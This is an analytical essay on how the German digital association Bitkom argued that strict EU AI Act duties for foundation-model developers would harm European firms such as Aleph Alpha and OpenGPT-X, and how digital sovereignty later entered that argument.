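# Bitkom's argument that strict AI model rules would hold back European and German developers

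## Who is Bitkom, and which rules and developers was the dispute about?

Bitkom is the main association of Germany's digital industry. In 2023, while the European Union was negotiating the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, Bitkom argued that strict duties for developers of large AI models would drive AI development out of Europe. Later it also argued that Europe needed its own AI for digital sovereignty, roughly the ability to choose, control or build the digital technology one relies on. Two German efforts to build large models were under way at the time, one by Aleph Alpha, a start-up in Heidelberg, and the other by OpenGPT-X, a publicly funded research project. What happened to them is the closest thing to a test of Bitkom's claim.

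### Members with different interests

In its October 2023 position paper on the AI Act negotiations, Bitkom (2023) said it had more than 2,200 member companies, which together had a turnover of 200 billion euros a year in Germany and employed more than two million people. They included about 1,000 small and medium-sized companies, over 500 start-ups and, in Bitkom's words, "almost all global players". Of the members, 82 percent had their headquarters in Germany, 8 percent elsewhere in the EU, 7 percent in the United States and 3 percent in the rest of the world. Bitkom reported spending about 4.56 million euros on lobbying in 2022, according to its entry in the German parliament's lobby register, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags Bitkom e.V.* (Lobbyregister, 2024).

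Under Bitkom's *Satzung* (2024), its statutes, a digital company needs only a seat or a permanent establishment in Germany to become an ordinary member, so the German subsidiary of an American group can join and vote like any other member. Aleph Alpha was also a member. Its lobby register entry from August 2023, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags Aleph Alpha GmbH* (2023), lists two memberships, Bitkom and the KI Bundesverband (the German AI Association), and includes the AI Act among the subjects on which the company lobbied.

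Both sides also had seats on Bitkom's presidium, its leading body of up to 16 people. Aleph Alpha's founder Jonas Andrulis joined for the first time when Bitkom chose a new presidium on 20 June 2023. The list of members that Bitkom (2023) published that day also included Marianne Janik, the head of Microsoft Germany. Microsoft was by then the main investor in OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

Firms like Microsoft and Aleph Alpha both develop or sell large models, so both save money if the law regulates particular uses of AI rather than the models themselves. But they are also rivals, and because much of the cost of compliance is fixed, it weighs more on a small developer. Andrulis made this complaint a month before he joined the presidium, writing that well-financed groups from outside Europe were calling for strong regulation and could meet it with hordes of lawyers, which start-ups could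 not. Sovereignty divides the two firms more sharply, because a ministry that insists on a European model gives Aleph Alpha a customer and may take one from Microsoft. Many other Bitkom members buy models and build products on them, and the less a model's developer has to test and document, the more these members have to find out for themselves.

Given its members' interests, such an association would probably find it fairly easy to agree that model developers should have lighter duties, and much harder to agree that buyers should prefer European models. This is only a guess, and it does not show that American companies wrote Bitkom's position. The membership figures cannot settle whether they did, because they do not cover who pays or who decides.

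There is some evidence on who pays for Bitkom, all of it from after 2023. Bitkom's first transparency report, *Transparenzbericht 2025* (2025), shows that in 2024 the 100 largest payers among its 2,286 members supplied just under half of the 15.6 million euros in fees. Fees rise with turnover or staff. Under the 2026 scale in Bitkom's fee rules, the *Beitragsordnung* (2025), a company that pays by turnover owes 3,500 euros a year on 5 million euros and about 148,500 euros on 1.4 billion. Bitkom is also phasing in a minimum fee of 50,000 or 100,000 euros for groups with worldwide turnover above 50 or 100 billion euros respectively, which suggests that some of the very largest had been paying less than that. Bitkom takes the wide spread of fees as proof of its independence from any single company. That seems fair, but it doesn't show what share comes from American members as a group. That share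 could easily be well above 7 percent, because the American firms with a German office tend to be big.

Each ordinary Bitkom member has one vote, whatever it pays. The working groups that draft positions aim for consensus and vote if they can't reach it. If fewer than 10 percent of those voting object, the position passes and Bitkom does not mention the minority. If between 10 and 33 percent object, it passes with a footnote recording the dissent. Above 33 percent, it fails, and the presidium can make the final decision. The October 2023 paper came from the working group on AI, and its only footnote gives an example and records no dissent. If the same rules applied then, either there was no vote or fewer than 10 percent of the voters objected. The German and American developers in the group, whoever they were, had therefore probably agreed on a position they could all accept.

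### Foundation models and the firms that build on them

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that other firms can adapt to many tasks. The training takes enormous computing power. OpenAI's GPT-3, the 2020 language model that the German projects set out to match, has 175 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Once a model is trained, another firm can turn it into a product by training it a little further on its own data or by sending it the right instructions. According to Aleph Alpha's *Start for the European AI language model Open GPT-X* (2022), more than 300 applications were already using GPT-3 by January 2022, through an interface and without free access to the model itself.

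The developer knows what data went into the model and how it behaved in testing, while the application firm knows what the product is for. In Bitkom's example, the same model could be used in a tool that detects skin cancer and in a system for handling job applications, without its developer knowing about either.

Lawmakers have to decide which duties fall on the developer of a model and which on the firm that applies it. One side argues that developers cannot assess the risks of uses they do not know about. Catelijne Muller of ALLAI, an organisation that works on responsible AI, took the other side before the Bundestag's digital committee in May 2023. In *Stellungnahme für den Bundestagsausschuss für Digitales*, Muller (2023) argued that developers can reasonably foresee many uses of their models, and that EU product safety law commonly works with foreseeable use. She went through the draft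 Act's requirements for high-risk AI and found only a few that a developer would struggle to meet without knowing the use. She added that only the developer could meet some of the others. Exempting developers would shift the burden to the firms that apply their models, many of them small, and might stifle the innovation that the exemption was supposed to protect.

The EU's member states wrote about general-purpose AI (GPAI) *systems*, while the Parliament wrote about foundation *models*. A model, such as GPT-4, is the component underneath a system that people can use, such as ChatGPT. The final Act uses the term "general-purpose AI models", which means much the same as the Parliament's term.

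### Three positions on model rules

The European Parliament, the Council (the member states' governments) and the European Commission negotiate a common text for an EU law of this kind in closed talks called a trilogue. The three institutions started with very different positions on large models.

The Commission published its draft in April 2021, well before ChatGPT. The draft sorted AI by use. The provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, would have to meet the duties in Articles 8 to 15 on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. The draft did not explicitly mention general-purpose AI. According to Bitkom's summary, the closest it came was a recital (a passage in the law's preamble) under which suppliers of pre-trained models should cooperate "as appropriate" with firms further down the chain.

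The Council adopted its position in December 2022. It defined a general-purpose AI (GPAI) system as one that its provider intends for generally applicable functions, such as speech recognition, translation or answering questions, and that may be used in many contexts and in many other systems. If such a system might be put to a high-risk use, its provider would have to meet the requirements of Articles 8 to 15. But those requirements would apply only to the extent that the Commission specified in a later implementing act, after consultation and an impact assessment. A provider could also avoid them entirely by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions.

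The Parliament went furthest. In the position it adopted in June 2023, it attached duties to the foundation model itself, whatever anyone later did with it. A developer would have to:

- identify, reduce and keep monitoring foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law;
- use only training data that it had checked for suitability and possible bias;
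- reach "appropriate" levels of performance, predictability, interpretability and cybersecurity, and keep them up over the model's whole life;
- cut the use of energy and other resources, and make consumption measurable;
- write technical documentation and instructions for the firms building on the model, and keep the documentation available to the authorities for ten years;
- run a quality management system and register the model in an EU database.

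Developers of models used in generative AI, which produces text, images or video, would also have to tell people that they were dealing with AI, build in safeguards against illegal content, and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the copyrighted material in their training data.

Under the Commission's draft, a small developer selling a language model to companies and public offices had no obligations for the model itself. Under the Council's text, it could avoid the obligations by ruling out high-risk uses in its instructions, though a firm that wanted to sell to hospitals or job centres would lose customers by doing so. Under the Parliament's text, which Bitkom rejected in October 2023, it had the same obligations as OpenAI, because they didn't vary with the size of the developer or the power of the model. The final Act kept some obligations for all general-purpose AI (GPAI) models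 and reserved the heavier ones for the most powerful.

### Aleph Alpha and OpenGPT-X in mid-2023

Andrulis founded Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg in 2019, after three years as a manager in AI research at Apple, according to Unternehmertag's *Jonas Andrulis*. In *Schriftliche Stellungnahme*, his written statement for the same Bundestag hearing as Muller's, he called Aleph Alpha the only company in Europe offering foundation models of comparable size. He said it had raised 28 million euros, three orders of magnitude less than OpenAI. He made both claims while asking for political support, but the funding gap was in fact very large.

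Aleph Alpha's product was a family of language models called Luminous. SiliconANGLE's *HPE, SAP back $500M+ funding round for language model developer Aleph Alpha* (November 2023) described three models, with 13, 30 and 70 billion parameters. They handled English, German, French, Italian and Spanish, and accepted images as well as text. Customers accessed the models through an interface and built them into their own software. Aleph Alpha also supplied a tool for explaining the models' answers that let engineers raise or lower the weight a model gave to parts of a prompt and see how the output changed.

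Aleph Alpha's intended customers were industry and government. Andrulis told the committee that public administration was already benefiting from AI, and he pitched his company to organisations that needed to understand a model and run it on their own machines. The clearest example of a large industrial user is Bosch, which said in November 2023 that it planned to use Aleph Alpha's technology in software for its employees and customers. Bosch also had a financial interest in the company, since its venture arm was leading that month's funding round of more than 500 million dollars with two other investors. SAP took part in the round too, so two more companies with seats on Bitkom's presidium now had a stake in Aleph Alpha.

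OpenGPT-X, by contrast, was a three-year research project that began in January 2022 with a budget of 19 million euros, of which the German economics ministry paid 14.9 million, according to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Startschuss für OpenGPT-X* (2022). Two institutes of the Fraunhofer Society, a large applied research organisation, led the ten partners. These included Aleph Alpha, the research centre in Jülich, the technical university in Dresden, the broadcaster WDR, the cloud company IONOS and the KI Bundesverband, the other association to which Aleph Alpha belonged.

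The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), also a partner, described how the work was divided. DFKI, Fraunhofer, Aleph Alpha and the consultancy Alexander Thamm were to develop the models on supercomputers in Jülich and Dresden, while WDR and the claims-handling firm ControlExpert would supply specialised data and test applications. The project aimed to build a European counterpart to GPT-3 in the same five languages as Luminous. Companies could use it through Gaia-X, a European initiative for decentralised cloud services, so that sensitive data need not leave Europe. The first planned fields were mobility, finance and media. In mid-2023 the project was halfway through its original term and had not yet released its best-known model, Teuken-7B.

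The two efforts overlapped in staff and purpose, but the rules would have affected them differently. Aleph Alpha kept its technology proprietary and needed paying customers, while OpenGPT-X was funded by a grant and had to deliver research results to its funder whether or not anyone bought them.

Both appealed to digital sovereignty, a term with several meanings. For some it means being able to build the technology oneself. Jörg Bienert, president of the KI Bundesverband, took this view in the preface to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Große KI-Modelle für Deutschland*, a 2023 feasibility study for a German AI supercomputing centre, arguing that only those who master the technology can shape its use. For others it means control over operations and data, in which case a foreign model running in a German data centre might be sovereign enough. Andrulis wanted operational independence, but he also wanted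 models to reflect European values and profits to stay in Europe. Bitkom's statutes list strengthening digital sovereignty as a goal but do not define the term. Its transparency report refers to sovereignty in the development, supply and use of key technologies, wording broad enough to cover both Aleph Alpha and Microsoft. Ralf Wintergerst named the digital sovereignty of Germany and Europe among his priorities on the day he was elected Bitkom's president in June 2023, but he did not connect it with the rules for AI models.

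## What did Bitkom argue, and when did sovereignty enter its case?

Bitkom made its case against rules for AI models between May and December 2023, in one position paper and at least five press releases. It never set out the whole argument in one place, but put together it goes roughly like this:

1. A foundation model can serve many purposes, and its developer cannot foresee them all.
2. The risks of AI depend on the purpose.
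3. So the developer cannot properly assess or reduce those risks, and a law that orders it to do so is unworkable.
4. Unworkable rules drive developers and experts out of Europe.
5. Europe then loses competitiveness and prosperity.

The warning in steps 4 and 5 came first. On 11 May, when the Parliament's committees voted on their draft, Bitkom (2023) quoted its president at the time, Achim Berg, as warning that bans or excessively strict requirements would only ensure that AI development took place outside Europe and that European experts used their knowledge elsewhere. Berg objected to blanket requirements for a technology, but he supported regulating applications that might carry a high risk, for instance in health care or transport, and thought the Parliament was right to spare the harmless ones.

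Ralf Wintergerst, his successor, repeated the warning on 9 October, as the German chancellor and the French president met. In Bitkom's *AI Act* (2023), he said that treating all general-purpose AI as high-risk would drive the AI scene out of the EU. He added that special rules for foundation models, such as making their developers liable for what others built on them, would cast serious doubt on the development of such models in Europe.

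Bitkom set out the reasoning in steps 1 to 3 in its position paper from the same month. It argued that risks arise in specific applications, and that a model can have too many unpredictable applications for anyone to regulate it sensibly in advance. It called many of the Parliament's requirements "disproportionately difficult or simply impossible" for developers to meet, but explained this only for the duty to assess and reduce risks. It wrote that a developer who does not know what the model is for will do this much worse than someone who does.

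Bitkom's warning that developers will leave appears only in the press releases, not in the position paper. In the releases, Bitkom named no firm that had left or planned to, and gave no estimate of what compliance would cost.

### One model, two uses

Bitkom's example for step 2 is a model used in both a skin cancer tool and a job application system. The cancer tool has to consider skin colour because it strongly affects the risk of skin cancer, but the application system must never do so. Training the model to ignore skin colour would make the cancer tool worse, and training it to pay attention to skin colour would make discrimination against applicants easier, so the right choice depends on how the model will be used.

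This is a good example, but it only shows that the developer cannot settle how much skin colour should count. If the training images include few people with dark skin, the cancer tool will probably miss more tumours in dark-skinned patients, and a supplier who has never seen the training data may not notice until it has tested the tool on many of them. The hiring system may have learned from the same data to associate certain jobs with a certain appearance. These flaws are in the model, so the developer is best placed to find and fix them. Muller had made much the same point to the Bundestag in May.

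The example also fits badly with step 1. The Parliament asked developers to deal with foreseeable risks, and Bitkom had foreseen both uses, medical imaging and recruitment, in a footnote. They are among the first uses anyone would list. A developer can't foresee everything, but that doesn't mean it can foresee too little to be worth writing down.

Bitkom proposed a better rule in the same paper, that requirements should fall on whoever is "best suited to control the risks". This rule would divide the Parliament's list of duties between the developer, who controls the training data and the model's security, and the firm that applies the model, which controls whether a recruiter sees a score and what a doctor does with a result. Developers would therefore have fewer duties than the Parliament wanted, but more than Bitkom was willing to accept.

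### Size and speed

In November the debate moved to a graded scheme that would put heavier duties on some models than on others. In Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), a press release of 23 November, Wintergerst rejected this too, because the scheme graded models by size, which he said does not measure risk. The objection has some merit, since a small model that ranks job applicants can do harm that a huge one translating manuals does not. But size is also a crude sign of what a model can do, and some dangers depend more on that than on the model's intended use.

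The final AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than a set amount of computation. Bitkom's *AI Act Simplification*, from June 2025, recommended reviewing this threshold every six months. Once tests were good enough, Bitkom wanted to supplement or replace the threshold with a direct assessment of dangerous capabilities, such as offensive hacking, advanced autonomy and helping to develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

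This is consistent with the objection to size, but much harder to reconcile with the claim that risks only arise in applications. Checking whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon means testing the model itself, before anyone has decided how to use it. Bitkom was by then suggesting changes to an existing law, so it may not have changed its mind about whether the EU should have regulated models at all. But it no longer wrote as if risk couldn't be assessed at the level of the model.

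Bitkom's other point was that models were developing so quickly that rigid rules would soon be obsolete. Wintergerst said this in *Europe on the brink of setting a decisive course for artificial intelligence* (2023), published the day before the decisive round of negotiations in December. He had already pointed to the EU's data protection regulation, which in his view still left firms legally uncertain after five years. This is probably the strongest part of Bitkom's case, partly because it doesn't depend on any of the five steps. But it supports rules that regulators can change quickly, and those need not be light. Bitkom later proposed one way to keep rules current, a review every six months.

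### What Bitkom wanted instead

In the October position paper, Bitkom asked the negotiators to drop the Parliament's approach and start from the Council's, with changes. It made five proposals:

- The Act should define general-purpose AI (GPAI) as "a directly usable AI application", so that the rules would not reach the model underneath.
- Firms along the value chain should have to share information, with the provider supplying technical documentation and instructions for use.
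- Providers who release their systems under open-source licences should have fewer duties than commercial ones.
- Copyright, energy use and data protection should stay out of the Act, which is mainly about product safety.
- Providers should be able to escape the high-risk duties by ruling out high-risk uses, as the Council had proposed. A customer who wanted such a use anyway could take on the duties by contract, and the provider would then have to hand over all the information needed to meet them.

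The first two proposals are in tension. Read strictly, Bitkom's definition would exclude a model that customers must first build into their own software, and might therefore remove any duty to document the model for them. Bitkom presumably did not intend this, since it wanted information passed along the whole chain. The contract clause would have helped a developer like Aleph Alpha sell to hospitals without taking on the high-risk duties itself. It would also have helped OpenAI, whose small German customers have little say over the contract terms.

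Bitkom added mandatory self-regulation of foundation models to its proposals on 23 November, when it backed the joint paper in which Germany, France and Italy called for it. On 5 December Wintergerst explained that he understood this to mean companies, research institutions, developers, associations and civil society would together work out requirements for models and adapt them as the technology changed. He insisted that this did not mean having no rules, and said the requirements could be very specific, covering technical documentation, ethical principles or safety standards.

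A firm can abandon self-regulation once it becomes expensive. Wintergerst listed who would write the rules and called the scheme binding, but "binding" means little here because he did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules or left.

The proposal also weakens step 3. If developers and others can write safety standards for models without knowing every use, then people can assess a model's safety at least in part. The remaining disagreement is about who should write the standards and how easy they should be to change. Bitkom had a reasonable case there, but this disagreement is much smaller than the one in the October paper.

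The December 2023 deal on the AI Act gave Bitkom only some of what it wanted. On 9 December its managing director, Bernhard Rohleder, called the agreement a success for show, at the expense of business and society (Bitkom, 2023). He complained that the Act would now regulate general-purpose AI (GPAI) models as a technology, whatever their use. He liked the codes of practice, which he called mandatory self-regulation, but said they covered only a small part of the requirements and the law itself fixed the rest. He saw a great risk that European companies would be unable to keep up with the technology.

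Bitkom soon softened its tone. On 30 January 2024, when Germany was about to approve the compromise, Wintergerst said in a statement (Bitkom, 2024) that approval could give companies urgently needed legal certainty, and that the most important thing was how the authorities interpreted and applied the rules.

### Why Europe in particular?

Step 4 has a gap. If nobody can assess a model's risks without knowing its use, American developers face that problem as much as German ones. The AI Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Aleph Alpha could not have escaped the rules by moving to California unless it also gave up the European customers it was seeking. American developers would have had to meet the same duties or stay out of Europe, and if some had stayed out, Aleph Alpha would have had fewer competitors.

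Even if the rules are bad, it takes a further premise to show that they are bad for European developers in particular. The most plausible is Andrulis's complaint of May 2023 that compliance burdens developers with less capital more. Another is that European developers sell mostly at home. OpenAI can launch a model in the United States first and comply with EU rules later, while a German start-up that sells to German ministries has to comply before it earns anything.

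Bitkom made neither argument in its 2023 statements on model rules. It came closest to the one about capital in *Deutschland zum KI-Hotspot machen*, a May 2025 paper on Germany as a place to develop AI. The paper noted that venture capital investment was 14 times higher in the United States than in Germany and five times higher in China, and that 74 percent of the world's venture capital for AI had gone to the United States in 2024. It called the shortage of venture capital a central weakness. But these figures appear in a chapter on financing start-ups, and Bitkom did not connect them with the rules for models.

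If fixed costs are the problem, the natural remedy is to give small developers fewer duties. A scheme with duties that rose with model size would have partly done this, because the largest models were mostly American. Bitkom called it the wrong track. An association that spoke only for small European developers would probably have liked parts of the scheme, but Bitkom also had the head of Microsoft Germany on its presidium, which gave it more reason to object. Its stated reason was that size is a bad measure of risk, and that may well have been the real one.

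The 2025 paper has one argument about relocation that is stronger than those of 2023. The new German government had assumed in its coalition agreement that developers of language models must pay for the copyrighted works they train on. Bitkom disputed this on legal grounds and warned that such a duty would push AI training abroad. Copyright largely depends on where the copying happens, so a developer could avoid a German payment duty by training abroad and still sell the model in Germany. Training abroad would not let it avoid duties that depend on where the model is sold.

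The paper also cites a 2024 Bitkom survey in which 45 percent of companies in Germany thought the AI Act would hinder AI development in Europe. Only about a fifth of companies were using AI at the time, and fewer were developing it, so the result mostly reflects the views of companies that did neither.

### Sovereignty enters the argument

In its 2023 statements on model rules, Bitkom talked about competitiveness and never used the word sovereignty, although it had published a position paper on sovereignty in 2015. Others were already worried about relying on foreign models. For the hearing in May 2023, the Bundestag's digital committee asked how Germany and Europe could avoid complete dependence on foundation models from elsewhere, given that nearly three quarters of the large ones came from the United States. Andrulis answered that question for Aleph Alpha.

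Bitkom's emphasis began to shift in January 2024. When the Commission announced help for AI start-ups, Bitkom (2024) quoted Rohleder as saying that people had spent recent months debating mostly regulation and had overlooked the need to build strong AI suppliers in Europe first. He wanted quick and simple access to supercomputers and better access to data, and he still wanted the German government to reconsider the AI Act. His call for strong European suppliers is close to an argument from sovereignty, but he did not use the word.

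Bitkom did invoke sovereignty at about the same time in a paper on EU research funding, *Europas Digitale Souveränität stärken* (2024). Bitkom asked for at least 200 billion euros for the next research programme, a quarter of it for digital technologies, and noted that Europe was already well behind the United States and China in AI. The paper does not discuss rules for AI models.

Bitkom apparently first linked its argument about regulation to digital sovereignty on 9 April 2025, in a response to the Commission's new plan for catching up with the United States and China in AI (Bitkom, 2025). Susanne Dehmel, a member of Bitkom's management, said that AI from Europe would make a decisive contribution to Europe's digital sovereignty, and that geopolitics and trade tensions with the United States made this more necessary than ever. She considered simpler regulation at least as important as the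 planned 20 billion euros for large AI data centres, and warned that the AI Act must not become a brake on European AI. The implied argument is that heavy rules slow down European AI, and that Europe is less sovereign without its own AI. But Dehmel was talking about the AI Act as a whole and did not mention the duties for models.

Her reason suggests that the change had more to do with Washington than with anything Bitkom had learned about regulation. Bitkom's later survey of 605 companies also suggests this. *Europas Weg in die digitale Souveränität* (2025) reports that the share of companies that trusted the United States fell from 51 percent in January 2025 to 38 percent that autumn, while the share that considered themselves strongly dependent on it rose from 41 to 51 percent.

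After April, Bitkom mostly kept the two subjects apart. Its June paper on simplifying the AI Act argues from feasibility and competitiveness and does not mention sovereignty. When Bitkom wrote about sovereignty, it asked mainly for computing power, cloud services and public contracts. In September 2025, for instance, Wintergerst said in *„Jupiter“ stärkt Deutschlands digitale Souveränität* (2025) that a new supercomputer in Jülich made Germany more sovereign.

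Bitkom had also changed the order of its priorities since Rohleder's call to build suppliers first. In its May 2025 paper, Bitkom wanted Germany to concentrate on AI applications in the short term while building up computing power and talent. Successful applications would then stimulate development of German foundational technology and so strengthen sovereignty in the medium to long term. Under this plan, a firm that builds good applications on an American model already contributes to German sovereignty.

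### What Bitkom means by sovereignty

In its May paper and its *Cloud & AI Development Act* (2025), published in July, Bitkom defined sovereignty as having top-level capabilities of one's own in key technologies and being able to choose freely among capable and trustworthy partners. It wrote in both that sovereignty does not mean self-sufficiency. In July it added that sovereignty should focus on "freedom of choice and resilient, diversified supply chains".

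A government that cares mostly about capabilities has a reason to keep a developer like Aleph Alpha in business, even if its models are somewhat worse. Buying from several foreign suppliers can be enough if the government mostly wants choice and is able to switch between them. The July paper leans towards choice. Bitkom wanted the public sector to be the anchor customer for European cloud services, but it also wanted procurement to stay open and said its aim was not to restrict market access.

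Over the following year the definition became a little stricter about foreign suppliers. In November 2025 Wintergerst's slides for the press conference on the survey, *Europas Weg in die digitale Souveränität*, added that a sovereign country does not depend one-sidedly on particular sources abroad. He also said that Europe needed its own products so that nobody could blackmail it. By 3 June 2026, when the Commission published a package of measures on technological sovereignty, safety from blackmail had become part of the definition. Bitkom (2026) quoted him as saying that being sovereign means having one's own digital capabilities, being free to choose and being safe from blackmail. A ministry that can choose among three American cloud providers has some choice but little protection against pressure from the American government.

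In the same statement, Wintergerst said that companies wanted less complexity, not more money, although Bitkom had asked the German government for at least 10 billion euros for AI a year earlier. In another Bitkom press release from 2026, he said that more independence required more investment by companies and less regulation from Berlin and Brussels. That is the most direct link he drew between regulation and sovereignty, and it concerns digital regulation in general. Demand for German AI seemed to support Bitkom's case by then. In Bitkom's *Zum Digital-Gipfel* (2026), from November, 96 percent of companies said they would prefer to use AI from Germany, though saying so in a survey didn't commit them to using it.

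Bitkom does not appear to have named Aleph Alpha or OpenGPT-X in any position paper or press release that ties model rules to sovereignty. The closest link is a 20-minute panel on "sovereign AI" at Bitkom's AI and data summit in September 2025. The panel included Andrulis and speakers from the French model developer Mistral, the cloud provider STACKIT and the consultancy Capgemini Invent, according to the programme entry *Panel* (2025). Other groups were more direct than Bitkom. *Ein KI-Ökosystem für Deutschlands Wettbewerbsfähigkeit*, a paper on the website of eco, another German internet industry association, names OpenGPT-X among the strengths of North Rhine-Westphalia and describes having and training one's own foundation models as decisive for digital sovereignty.

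## Who else made the argument, and did it change the law?

In 2023, Aleph Alpha and the German AI Association (KI Bundesverband) argued that strict rules for models would leave Europe dependent on American technology, a connection Bitkom had not made.

### The argument from sovereignty

In his statement to the Bundestag in May 2023, Andrulis wrote that the leading American companies were spending tens of billions to secure their dominance, against Aleph Alpha's 28 million. He argued that Europe's only chance was for its industry and public administration to adopt AI fast, and that buying from European suppliers would strengthen a "sovereign ecosystem". He thought regulation was making this harder, mainly by creating uncertainty. The draft Act kept changing, contained many undefined legal terms and left the details to standards bodies and regulators, so it might take years for the European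 Court of Justice to settle what it meant. He said customers were already taking the rules into account in contract negotiations, which raised suppliers' costs considerably.

If he was right, the AI Act could have hurt Aleph Alpha in 2023, two years before its rules for models took effect. But he gave no example of a contract that Aleph Alpha lost or had to renegotiate. His complaint is also more about unclear rules than strict ones. A loose code of conduct, with penalties to follow at some later date, would have left customers uncertain too.

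Andrulis objected more specifically to the duties for foundation models in Article 28b of the Parliament's draft. He argued that a small company would need to have or buy expertise in constitutional law and environmental protection to show that it had dealt with such a wide range of foreseeable risks, and that nobody could predict the cost.

He did accept that firms using generative AI for high-risk purposes needed to know the developer's methods and control where the model ran. Aleph Alpha sold that transparency and control, and a legal duty to provide them would probably have been more awkward for OpenAI.

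The German AI Association represents more than 400 small companies, start-ups and entrepreneurs. In the foreword to its *Towards the finish line* (July 2023), its president, Jörg Bienert, agreed with Andrulis that big foreign companies could cope with regulation and would even ask for more. He argued that regulation kept new competitors out, so the leading American and Chinese companies would become more dominant and the EU would become "dangerously dependent on foreign technology". The association also pointed out that the Commission's impact assessment had not covered duties for models, so there was no official estimate of what they would cost.

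But the association did want some rules for models. It proposed that developers document their training data and safety measures for the authorities, test their models' cybersecurity to EU standards, and put them through benchmark tests that a certification authority would design and supervise. One of its members, super.AI, explained why a firm that builds on other companies' models might want such rules. It used GPT-4 and had to hope that OpenAI would meet its obligations. If it suspected that OpenAI had not, it did not know whether it could keep using the model or who would be liable.

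By November the association was giving this problem more weight. In a statement on the final negotiations, the German AI Association (2023) agreed with the German, French and Italian governments that the Act should focus on applications. It opposed a heavier tier of duties for the most capable models, but still wanted a clear list of minimum duties that model developers would owe to the firms using their models. Without good documentation, it argued, those firms would face liability risks they could not manage and would adopt less AI. European developers might then lose customers to richer rivals that could promise to cover customers' legal costs.

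This may be the best argument against Bitkom's position, and it came from an association that mostly agreed with Bitkom. A small developer can't offer to pay its customers' damages, but it can give them documentation, which is easier to trust when the law requires it. Some model rules could therefore help a company like Aleph Alpha, even though they also burden it.

### The executives' open letter

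The sovereignty argument reached a much wider audience in the summer of 2023, after the Parliament had adopted its position. In the *Open letter to the representatives of the European Commission*, about 150 executives, researchers and investors warned that the draft would "jeopardise Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty". They wrote that innovative companies might move abroad and that investors might withdraw their money from European foundation models.

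The signatories included the heads of Siemens and Deutsche Telekom, the three founders of the French model developer Mistral, the head of DFKI, which was a partner in OpenGPT-X, and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun. Andrulis did not sign. Achim Berg signed as Bitkom's former president. His successor, Ralf Wintergerst, signed only as head of the security technology company Giesecke+Devrient. The letter therefore shows what the two men were willing to sign, but it was not a Bitkom position.

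The signatories accepted more regulation than their warning suggests. They wanted enforceable requirements to develop models carefully and test their safety before release. They thought the law should state only broad principles, and that an expert body at EU level should apply and adapt them as the technology changed.

One of the three initiators was Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for digital affairs who had become Mistral's main lobbyist. According to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a Brussels group that tracks corporate lobbying, he had called for more regulation while in office in 2022, even if that meant different rules in Europe and the United States.

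American companies could make most of the same argument without the part about sovereignty. On 29 September 2023, 15 industry associations published a *Joint industry call for a risk-based AI Act that truly fosters innovation*. They included the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU and several other groups that represent American technology firms, as well as Germany's eco and BVDW. They wanted the Act to cover foundation models only in high-risk applications and to let developers forbid such uses. Bitkom, which did not sign, wanted much the same.

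### Why the German government was receptive

The German economy ministry was already worried about dependence on American AI models before the Parliament's committees voted on their draft. BMWK's *KI-Roundtable zu großen KI-Modellen* (2023), a briefing dated 18 April 2023, prepared the ministry's leadership for a video conference with large companies and AI start-ups. Officials wrote that this growing dependence acutely threatened Germany's digital sovereignty and the competitiveness of its whole economy. They wrote that German companies would have to share sensitive data with foreign suppliers, would find it hard to switch, and would have little influence over the models' quality.

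The officials proposed that companies invest more, and did not ask for lighter rules. They advised against bringing up public funding because it was doubtful that the budget had any money for it. Lighter rules would have looked attractive in that position because they cost the budget nothing, though this link does not appear in the briefing.

The ministry relied partly on others in forming its view. Many of its figures came from a ministry-funded feasibility study by the German AI Association. In an earlier memo, BMWK's *Roundtable zu großen KI-Modellen* (2023), officials proposed that the association open the meeting and that Aleph Alpha be invited.

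Six months later the ministry was also arguing about the rules. On 30 October the economy ministers of Germany, France and Italy met industry representatives in Rome. In their joint press release (in the Italian Embassy in Paris' *Italia, Germania e Francia rafforzano la cooperazione sull'intelligenza artificiale*), Germany's Robert Habeck called for "innovation-friendly regulation on AI, including general purpose AI", with rules where specific risks arise in applications. The ministers also wanted AI at the core of EU industrial policy and said their cooperation would help ensure "strategic sovereignty". The Peninsula reported that the French minister, Bruno Le Maire, complained that the EU had invested 5 billion euros in AI the year before and the United States 50 billion.

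### From deadlock to deal

By October the Parliament and Spain, which was leading the talks for the member states, were discussing a tiered scheme with stricter rules for the most capable models. Jascha Bareis's Verfassungsblog article *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) says these rules would have included attempts to break a model's safeguards before release and outside audits afterwards. On 10 November the talks stalled because France, Germany and Italy opposed such rules. The Parliament's negotiators walked out, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023) reported that France had led the opposition and Germany and Italy had joined it.

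On 18 November, the governments of Italy, France and Germany circulated their alternative, the joint paper *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), which Bitkom backed five days later. They wrote that the inherent risks lay in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology. Developers of foundation models would follow codes of conduct, and the only mandatory element would be to publish a model card, a document describing each model's capabilities and limits. The card might include the number of parameters, the intended use, and the results of bias studies and security tests.

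An AI governance body could help write guidelines and check the cards. Companies could report breaches to this body, which should make suspected violations public. There would be no sanctions at first. After an observation period and an impact assessment, the EU could introduce them if developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules and did not correct the problem. The governments also opposed any two-tier scheme.

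They justified this partly by the need for European developers that would "carry our voice and values" in the global race, which is close to a sovereignty argument. Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, argued from competition, saying in Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023) that Europe had to regulate applications and not the technology if it wanted to play in the top AI league.

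A Parliament official called the paper a declaration of war, Euractiv reported. On 28 November a group of AI experts wrote to the German government that if the AI Act dropped foundation models, its weakening or collapse would be a "historic failure". Bareis, who quoted their letter in Verfassungsblog, thought the paper amounted to lofty principles that nobody would check or enforce. That is slightly unfair, because the governments suggested a body that could check the cards. But they proposed no penalties at first, so developers risked at most bad publicity.

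The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December. The member states approved the text unanimously on 2 February 2024, according to the BMWK (2024), and the Parliament approved it in March.

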